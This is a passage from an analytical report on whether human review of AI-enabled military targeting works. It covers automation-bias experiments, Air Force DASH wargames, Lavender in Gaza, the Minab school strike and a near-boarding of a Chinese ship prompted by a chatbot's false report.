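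The results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to AI, but weaker evidence that these soldiers were too cautious. An officer may reasonably demand more proof from a system whose reasoning is hidden, particularly if many civilians could die. Researchers would need to know which strikes the soldiers should have approved to show that they were too cautious.

People may also ignore AI advice altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets watch video clips of around 20 seconds each, as if they were operating a remote gun that protected a patrol. In each clip a stranger appeared, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a phone or camera. Cadets clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software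 produces, and the labels could be right or wrong.

The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyesight enough to give the software little weight. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But the explanation fits the difference between the tasks, since an analyst can check the label on a visible object at a glance, but not a ranking of thirty aircraft by time, distance and fuel.

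Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. Skitka's students had their hands and eyes busy with a joystick, and the aid gave its advice before they had formed a view. The West Point cadets had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so they had a position to defend. Analysts using Maven usually see the software's label first and may have many other things to do. In these respects, their job looks more like Skitka's 1999 experiment than the newer ones.

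### What US officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Paul Lushenko (2026) of the US Army War College surveyed a more senior group, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a major war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed.

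The officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust also fell when people operated the technology manually, so the officers did not want as much human control as possible. Greater precision raised trust from 0.59 to 0.70. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 at the highest level. International regulation increased trust, but adoption of the same technology by China or Russia made no difference.

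One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Lushenko argues that such results contradict the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that officers distinguish between systems, but stated trust is a poor guide to how people behave when busy. The students in Skitka's study followed an aid even though they underestimated its reliability.

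The survey also gave officers information that a commander receiving a recommendation would not have in practice, such as how precise the system is at that moment and how many civilians it will kill. Although the study is about strategic decisions, its scenario describes a technology that Army forces use on the battlefield, not software that gives advice in a war room.

Officers may also use systems they don't trust. Lushenko (2023) called this a serious problem in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. Officers whose headquarters has adopted Maven may have little choice about using it, so their scepticism helps only if they have time to check a recommendation and are free to refuse it.

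### Does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

Keeping a person involved is supposed to combine human judgment with the machine's speed and accuracy. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this idea with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together.

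People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

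The earlier example of the officer and the software shows why. The software is right 95 percent of the time, so an officer who always follows it will be too. If the officer instead overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, the pair will be right 87.5 percent of the time. To do better than 95 percent, the officer has to recognise the cases where the software is wrong, which make up 17 percent of their disagreements. If the officer could do this perfectly, the pair would be right 99 percent of the time.

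The students in Skitka's study got an average of 88.7 of the 100 events right with the aid, almost exactly what they would have scored by always following it.

These experiments used systems that are now well out of date, so the average loss doesn't predict how people will do with current AI. As AI improves, it will outperform people more often, and Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in the cases where it did. But people may also learn when to defer to it. The West Point and Israeli experiments have since added evidence on when military personnel accept advice. Neither was designed to test whether a soldier with AI does better than the AI alone, so that question remains open for targeting.

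### What training can be credited with

A second experiment in Skitka's NASA report provides the clearest evidence that training reduces automation bias. It used the same flight task with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second group learned that they had to check them. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

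Students who learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who were told only that they could check. Students who were told that they must check followed an average of 3.31, which was not reliably better than 3.84. Adding a second person or the word "Verify" to the aid's messages did not help either. An order to check may fail because people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

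None of the training reduced omission errors, in which people miss an event that the aid failed to flag. This makes sense, because people can check a wrong instruction when the aid gives one, but to catch an event it missed, they have to keep watching everything themselves, which the aid was supposed to make unnecessary.

It is harder to know how much training helped at West Point. Cadets differ from civilians in how they are selected, their motivation and their career plans, as well as in what they have learned. If knowledge of AI explained the cadets' better results, people who knew more about AI should have followed wrong advice less often, but background in AI had no significant effect in the model that compared the two groups. Practice scores had no significant effect either. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. A fairer test would randomly assign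 some cadets to the training and compare them with cadets who hadn't yet had it.

Training can also make people trust a system too much, as it did when the Army taught Patriot crews to trust theirs without question. It works best when it teaches people how the particular system they use fails, but those lessons no longer apply when someone replaces the model. So far, training has made people less likely to follow wrong advice when the contrary evidence is in front of them. Even so, the trained students in Skitka's experiment followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions, and they were no better at noticing what the aid had missed.

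## What have command exercises with AI measured?

Experiments on automation bias usually give people one simple item at a time, such as an aircraft to identify. The US Air Force has tested AI on tasks closer to headquarters work, in which military staff had to plan airstrikes or protect a disabled ship under time pressure. In the best-known result, people took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. These exercises are good evidence that software can take over much of the planning work, but they provide much less evidence on whether officers can check the plans, because most of the published figures describe the software's output.

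### Three experiments in 2025

The Air Force calls the series DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each round, developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building small AI tools and testing them with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions. Each of the first three rounds covered one small part of the process.

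DASH 1, in April 2025, tested software for identifying which actions are possible and permissible, such as attacking an enemy vehicle or resupplying a friendly unit. Four companies and a military team wrote the software. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes it as AI agents that start work without waiting for a prompt. American and Canadian battle managers went through one scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software.

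Battle managers took about a seventh of the time to make the average decision when they used the AI tools, according to the official press release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The tools also generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". If that means the error rate was the same, someone would also have to weed out three times as many invalid solutions. Practice may explain part of the gain in speed, since the battle managers used the tools in their second run.

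In DASH 2, held in July 2025, crews had to choose the best weapon for a target. Six companies and a military team built tools that ranked the options, often with reasons, and the Air Force compared crews with and without them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools produced options in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many as human-only teams, with similar accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

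Other figures for the same round are hard to reconcile with these. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said that the software took about 8 seconds and produced ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes and produced three. Those times would make the software about 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times as fast. The two officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task.

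DASH 3, in September 2025, moved on to whole courses of action. A plan for a bomber attack, for example, might also include refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and a military team. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the figures of 19 minutes and 48 percent for people, and under a minute and 97 percent for the best tool.

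Ohlund gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and people often forgot or misremembered the details. Meanwhile, the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software.

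The 48 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how experienced planners would do on familiar problems. The comparison is also between the single best tool and people in general. A headquarters choosing software would want to know how the other tools did, and how the best one would do with data its developers hadn't prepared.

### Combining the tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions in an experiment called MASH. In each chain of tools, one recommended actions, a second matched weapons to them, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies built the tools in each chain, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Members of the Space Force joined the crews.

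Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the software it could complete five or six in that time. Henley quotes him in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* but gives no average for all the crews. Some of the improvement may have come from the week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (July 2026), Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that "initial trends" resembled the earlier results.

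A chain of tools can be less accurate than any tool in it. If the first two tools are each right 90 percent of the time and the third 97 percent, and their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chain is right 79 percent of the time. MASH was a chance to measure this, but the public accounts give no accuracy figures.

Another DASH round followed in July 2026. Developers built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, an Air Combat Command press release from September 2026. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement could change during the scenario. The press release contains no figures for speed or quality. The Air Force presumably has some, because software at the event assessed runs with and without the companies' tools in real time.

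### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The claim that about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq-war targeting cell of more than 2,000 rests on weaker evidence. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which ranged from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets.

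Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. But the study gives no reference for the comparison, and no times, target counts or error rates. Probasco deliberately left out details of how the system works in use because it was operational. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeats the figure from the same study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

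The two numbers may also not count the same kinds of people. Probasco writes that the corps had roughly 20 people "in its targeting cell", while the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. The larger number may include people who supported the cell from elsewhere, and the smaller one apparently leaves out the developers at the 21 or more companies that worked on Maven. The exercises also lacked the real civilians and hidden enemies that the Iraq cell had to deal with. The online summary, CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes the achievement as "artillery firing efficiency", a narrower claim than doing everything the Iraq cell did.

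Maven may well save a lot of labour even if the true ratio is far below 100 to one. But according to Probasco, Army leaders also hoped to use it to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else and one person made each decision, they would have 72 seconds for each target.

### Producing options and reviewing them

An officer who writes a plan does some of the checking along the way, because working out each aircraft's fuel shows whether it can complete the mission. An officer who receives a finished plan has to check it separately. The published speed figures are much lower when they include people's time:

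| Experiment | What was timed | How many times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decisions by people with the tools | 7 |
| DASH 2 | Recommendations by the tools | 16 (Ohlund) or 120 (from Claude's times) |
| DASH 3 | Courses of action from the tools | More than 19 (from the reported times) |
| MASH | Taskings completed by one crew with the tools | 5 or 6 (one officer's estimate) |

The tasks and tools differed, so the table can't show that human review caused the gap. But this is the pattern to expect if people become the slowest part of the process. Suppose a plan takes 19 minutes to produce and 5 to review. Cutting production to one minute reduces the total from 24 minutes to 6. If the officer then reviews three machine plans instead of one, the total rises to 16 minutes, and more than half of the time saved is lost. If the reviewer is already busy, faster production only lengthens the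 queue of plans waiting for review.

No officer could review everything the DASH 2 tools produced, since 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. The tools ranked their solutions so that people could concentrate on the best few, which makes the quality of the ranking more important than the average quality of the list. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Even the original tool could be useful if the invalid recommendations were all at the bottom of the list, but it could be dangerous if they were often at the top. The published figures don't show where they ranked.

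The Air Force expects people to do less of the work of creating decisions in future. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a person in the loop as someone who helps to create the decision. A person on the loop receives prioritised recommendations, all made by the computer, and "will then just make some final decisions". Usually, "in the loop" describes anyone whose approval the system needs, but Ohlund's distinction is useful because the out-of-the-loop problem is more likely when people only approve finished plans.

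### Who decided that a plan was viable?

The Air Force evaluated the DASH 3 plans itself, according to Breaking Defense. Neither that article nor the official release identifies the judges or explains their criteria. It is also unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how many plans they assessed. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much of the gap between tools might be due to chance. Viability is also a limited test, because a workable plan can still be worse than another or cause more harm to civilians.

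Official accounts also differ on how serious the software's mistakes were. After DASH 2, Claude told The War Zone that the machine's plans weren't always viable. He gave the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. A battle manager at the same event told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. After DASH 3, Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations.

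Part of this difference probably comes from how each source defines hallucination. Henley describes hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, which would include the 3 percent of even the best tool's plans that weren't viable. Ohlund must have meant something narrower, such as invented facts. *The War Zone* used the word in its headline for plans that overlooked the weather, which is a planning error rather than an invention.

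The tools may also have improved. In DASH 3, they worked from a fixed set of data that people had checked, which is an established way to reduce hallucinations. But the round didn't clearly test whether developers had fixed the problem with weather. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand, a method called white carding. Ohlund said weather wasn't a primary focus.

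### Would operators have caught a bad plan?

None of the public accounts mentions anyone planting errors to see whether operators noticed them. The operators did find some mistakes. In MASH, they were asked to look for flaws in the software's logic and report them to developers who sat directly behind them. Soldiers in the Army exercises noticed that a Maven algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and worked with developers to improve it. These cases show that users can spot problems, but not what share they miss. People asked to find flaws are likely to be more alert than officers using the same software routinely.

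Accurate software gives operators few chances to show whether they would catch an error. If 3 percent of plans are bad and an operator reviews 20, the chance that all 20 are good is 54 percent. Trust can therefore grow without testing the operator's ability to review. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, said that her trust increased even though some outputs were only "about 80% solutions". She treated them as a starting point, which suggests she was still thinking about the plans, but the published results don't show how much her changes improved the plans.

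People produced viable plans only 48 percent of the time in DASH 3, which raises Bainbridge's objection again, because they might also struggle to recognise a bad plan from a machine. But recognising a bad plan is a different ability from devising a good one. An officer who couldn't have devised a complicated refuelling plan may still notice that the tanker is too far away.

People find it harder to check a plan that relies on equipment they don't know. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of sending a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do it without risking a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Software is especially helpful to people in his position because it can suggest options they wouldn't have considered, but they are also less able to tell when those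 suggestions are wrong.

Workload data could show whether the tools leave people with more capacity to check plans. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected such data in DASH 2 and took part in the analysis of the July 2026 round, but the official accounts give only the conclusions, not the figures. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's work on the 2026 round, said that good human-machine teams can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". That is plausible, but a crew can use the freed capacity either to check plans or to handle more of them. Sochia described handling more, and at six taskings an hour his team would have ten minutes for each.

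### How much planning work the software can take over

The strongest finding is that software can quickly assemble options that meet many constraints at once. A battle manager in DASH 2 said that a single attack may need two weapons on different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link, and that finding them all takes a long time. Keeping track of these details strains a person's working memory, but a computer can store them while it searches the combinations. There was a large gain in speed in each 2025 round, even though the tasks and tools differed, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one scenario.

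Some of the planning work shifts to preparing and maintaining the tools. Developers in DASH 2 struggled to combine data from different sources, and the best tool in DASH 3 depended on its company's preparation. In a war, somebody would have to keep the data current as units lose equipment and the enemy changes tactics. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

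### What an experiment on human review would need

With a few changes, the DASH format could properly test how well operators review AI recommendations. The organisers already use white cards to introduce bad weather, and could introduce faulty recommendations in the same way. Some should be obviously wrong and others convincing, such as an otherwise sound attack plan that uses the wrong sensor for the conditions. The organisers should also remove good options from some lists to see whether operators notice that they are missing.

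An exercise would need to score three groups of plans: those people write alone, those the software produces alone, and those people approve or correct after seeing the software's version. Published figures from DASH 3 cover the first two groups but not the third, which would show whether the reviewer improves the software's plans. Judges from outside the programme should score all the plans without knowing where they came from. Half the crews should start with the software and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

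To test whether people can keep up with AI, organisers would have to vary how fast recommendations arrive and record how many bad plans operators catch, how many good ones they reject and how long they take. One measure alone could mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every bad plan, while a tool that rejects nothing never turns down a good one. Asking operators to explain the situation at random moments would test whether they still understand it, and switching the software off without warning would test whether they can carry on without it.

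Such a test is feasible in a two-week event. If the true catch rate were 80 percent, 100 planted errors would measure it to within about 8 percentage points. For errors to appear in a realistic 3 percent of plans, operators would have to review about 3,300 plans. At five minutes each, that is 275 hours of work, or about 14 hours for each of 20 operators. The real margin would be wider, because several results from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. Two weeks is also too short to show how well officers catch errors after months of using a reliable system, so the Air Force would need to keep planting errors in routine training after the tools enter service.

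## What did the wars in Gaza and Iran show about human review at speed?

The wars in Gaza and Iran tested human review on a far larger scale than exercises, which can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. But most of what the public knows about review in these wars comes from anonymous officers and officials. The Pentagon has not released its findings on the worst known mistake, a missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Officers described reviews in Gaza that lasted seconds. In the Minab strike, the failure reportedly came earlier in the process, when commanders went ahead with targets whose data was years out of date.

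### Twenty seconds for each name in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer told the Guardian about having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

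Confirming that a target is a man catches only one kind of error and can't distinguish a fighter from a male relative who now uses the fighter's old phone. The officers said the army let them adopt Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. A database can also contain scores that a model produced, so part of this dispute is about wording. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) refers more cautiously to "automated digital tools" in Gaza, some of which use AI. For human review, whether analysts examined each target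 independently matters more than what the system is called.

The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the army had originally required two pieces of human intelligence to corroborate a Lavender recommendation, but cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the paper that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. If so, the amount of checking varied between units, and the 20 seconds reported earlier may describe one step in one part of the process. The military told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, but it has not published data that would let outsiders check this.

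The officers in Abraham's report said they knew that Lavender made mistakes but did little checking because their superiors had decided that was enough. A commentator in Responsible Statecraft gave a different reason, warning that people who approve targets could be "simply rubber stamping" them because the machine seems so smart. The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were reluctant to follow AI advice, which seems to contradict the officers' account, but participants in an experiment are free to refuse.

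The short reviews also seem to have been a choice. A hundred officers working eight hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about 46 days. At 20 seconds per name, they would have finished in about two hours. An army at war may not want to wait 46 days, but it could have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each name and still finished far sooner than that.

### How fast the Iran campaign went

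The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, but that its AI mostly helps the military identify unknown or moving targets. The military usually picks fixed targets, such as bases, from lists that people compile in advance.

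Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Albergotti reports that neither the military nor Palantir has indicated that it wants to take people out of the decision to strike. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor, without giving a figure, that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target.

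The table assumes that every target needed one hour of one person's time, all of it during the campaign. It includes an early count of nearly 2,000 targets in four days. The last column also assumes three eight-hour shifts, with each reviewer busy 70 percent of the time. Performance tends to fall above that level.

| Period | Targets struck | Targets an hour | Reviewers at work at any moment | Total reviewers needed |
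|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 42 | 42 | About 180 |
| First four days | Nearly 2,000 | 21 | 21 | About 90 |
| First 38 days | Over 13,000 | 14 | 14 | About 60 |

These numbers are only an illustration, mainly because staff had prepared many of the targets before the war. At an hour per target, twenty reviewers could check 1,000 prepared targets in just over six working days, so a fast opening attack doesn't require fast reviews. But the table counts only targets that US or Israeli forces struck, and reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. An hour may be far too long for a launcher that is about to move and far too short for a building in a crowded city. A lawyer, an imagery analyst and a weapons specialist might each need to review the same target.

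Even so, 180 people is not many for the US military. If reviewers had too little time, it was probably because commanders hadn't assigned enough qualified people or started early enough, not because the task was impossible.

A military can also run out of targets it has prepared in advance. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. After that, more of the military's targets would be new, and staff would have less time to study them before a strike.

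### How a school became a target

On the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The intended target was a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. In 2013 the school and the base were in the same compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Images from December 2025 show what appear to be many people playing in the school's yard.

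The military's data still showed the older layout. A separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, but its findings never reached the target database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on a CNN investigation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

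Three sources told CNN that the military's two target databases, MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS, both carried warnings to update the information on the Iranian targets before using it. The sources said senior commanders disregarded the warnings for "expediency".

CNN's sources attributed the decision to pressure from Pentagon leaders, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua. The sources said these leaders had pressed officers to supply targets quickly in the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts at Central Command therefore updated "high-level" targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, because these posed the most direct threat to US forces. Many low-level targets still had old data when the attack began, some of it a decade old.

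Updating the most dangerous targets first is a reasonable way to protect one's own forces, but it does little to protect civilians. It favors launchers, which can move and fire, over fixed sites with old entries, where someone may since have built a school. For example, if 200 targets on a hypothetical list have ten-year-old data, and one of them gains a school, a clinic or homes each year, then by the time of the attack about ten would have civilians where the database shows none.

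Commanders could have taken every target with old data off the list until someone checked it, so the analysts' shortage of time did not by itself cause the strike. But a target apparently stayed on the list unless someone removed it. On-the-loop supervision has the same weakness, because the action goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing.

Sources still disagree about how many people died:

| Source | Reported deaths |
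|---|---|
| O'Connor, November 2026 | 156 civilians, including 120 children |
| Iranian state media, quoted by The New Arab | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Xinhua's summary of CNN's report | Nearly 200, most of them children |

Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave a figure of at least 175 in March, and several American publications have also used it. No investigation has been published, so it is hard to tell whether the lower count is a correction or is based on a different definition.

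### Were people or AI to blame?

AI probably did not select the school as a target. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list that Central Command had built over decades and military lawyers could scrutinise. People had failed to notice the changes in the satellite images or to record public information about the school. The school appeared even in Iranian business listings, according to Reuters.

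The same experts said that human reviewers normally recheck such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did so in this case. This order seems backwards, because a person has to spot an anomaly before the software checks for one.

Albergotti's article suggests that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. CNN's later reporting weakens that defence, because a warning that the data was old would have given them a reason. The reporting still suggests that people were at fault, but more the commanders who disregarded the warnings than the analysts who overlooked a fence.

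In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) also holds the institution responsible. She compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. The US government called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". If the military keeps making preventable errors with different technology, replacing the technology may not be enough to stop them.

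Other critics think this separates people and AI too neatly. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. If software can plan 1,000 strikes in a day, leaders have a reason to demand 1,000 targets, and analysts then have more old entries to check.

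That is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't show how much difference AI made. Militaries carried out large opening attacks from prepared lists long before Maven existed. To settle this, investigators would need to know how many strikes Central Command could have planned without the software, and whether it would have cut the low-level targets first. If Minab would have been on a shorter list too, the old data and the decision to use it are enough to explain the strike.

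### What the Pentagon has disclosed

President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. ProPublica reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, stood beside him and said the matter was under investigation. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk strike next to the school. By 11 March, Turse was reporting an early Pentagon finding that a US "targeting error" was to blame.

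The formal investigation then slowed down. Investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. But the case stayed with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence, according to three sources in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

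The delay matters for fixing mistakes as well as for accountability. After the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, official inquiries explained which settings and rules had failed, and the Army changed some of them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies current practice can speed up that kind of error.

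### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), citing anonymous sources, first reported this for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The fullest retelling is The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. An analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard report, and sent it up the chain of command, where commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air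 and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, found that its contents came from AI, and called off the operation.

The formatting may have done as much harm as the false conclusion. Readers of an intelligence report assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, and nothing in the usual layout showed that a chatbot had done it instead. The report came from Special Operations Command Pacific, according to a later letter from three senators, but the ship was in the Middle East. Readers in another command may have found it harder to ask the analyst how solid the claim was.

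Human review eventually caught the error, after the analyst had missed it and the first commanders had acted on it. The officials who caught it were examining one report before an armed boarding that could have set off a crisis with China. They had time to look again and a strong reason to. Minab was one low-level target among more than 1,000, so it's not surprising that it got less attention.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. Nobody has published a count of these errors, so catching this one doesn't show that the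 process catches most of them.

### The hearing and the senators' letter

Congress took up the subject at a hearing on 16 September, two days before CNN published its report on the ship. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

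Days later, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to examine Minab and the aborted boarding, and to find out whether the military had kept other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting from the public. They also criticised a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats governance rules as obstacles to adopting AI faster.

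The senators' letter refers to public reports of "an AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data" in Minab. The reports fit the evidence about old data, but they don't establish that the platform chose the school. IANS notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure. The senators also wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No review process can guarantee that, so it would be more useful to ask how many errors reviewers catch and how many they miss.

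### Evidence that AI helped

The software's clearest benefit in Iran was speed, which US commanders valued. It is harder to say whether it also made targeting more accurate, because neither the US nor Israel has published error rates for strikes with and without it. O'Connor's article questions whether the speed brought strategic success, since Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping almost nine months after the war began.

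Minab provides some evidence that software can help reviewers. A surveillance tool had reportedly detected changes at the school that the target list did not reflect. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps will flag similar problems for human review. Reviewers could keep up with the alerts even if many were false alarms. If the check flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, 20 reviewers working separately could spend an hour on each flagged target and finish in two and a half hours. But an alert helps only if someone has to resolve it before the strike, and in Minab commanders reportedly overrode the warnings they had.

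### Which causes does the evidence support?

Five different failures could explain why human review did not stop a mistake. The public evidence supports them to different degrees:

| Possible cause | Lavender in Gaza | School in Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Officers report 20 seconds, though apparently by choice | Supported for the analysts updating targets | No clear evidence |
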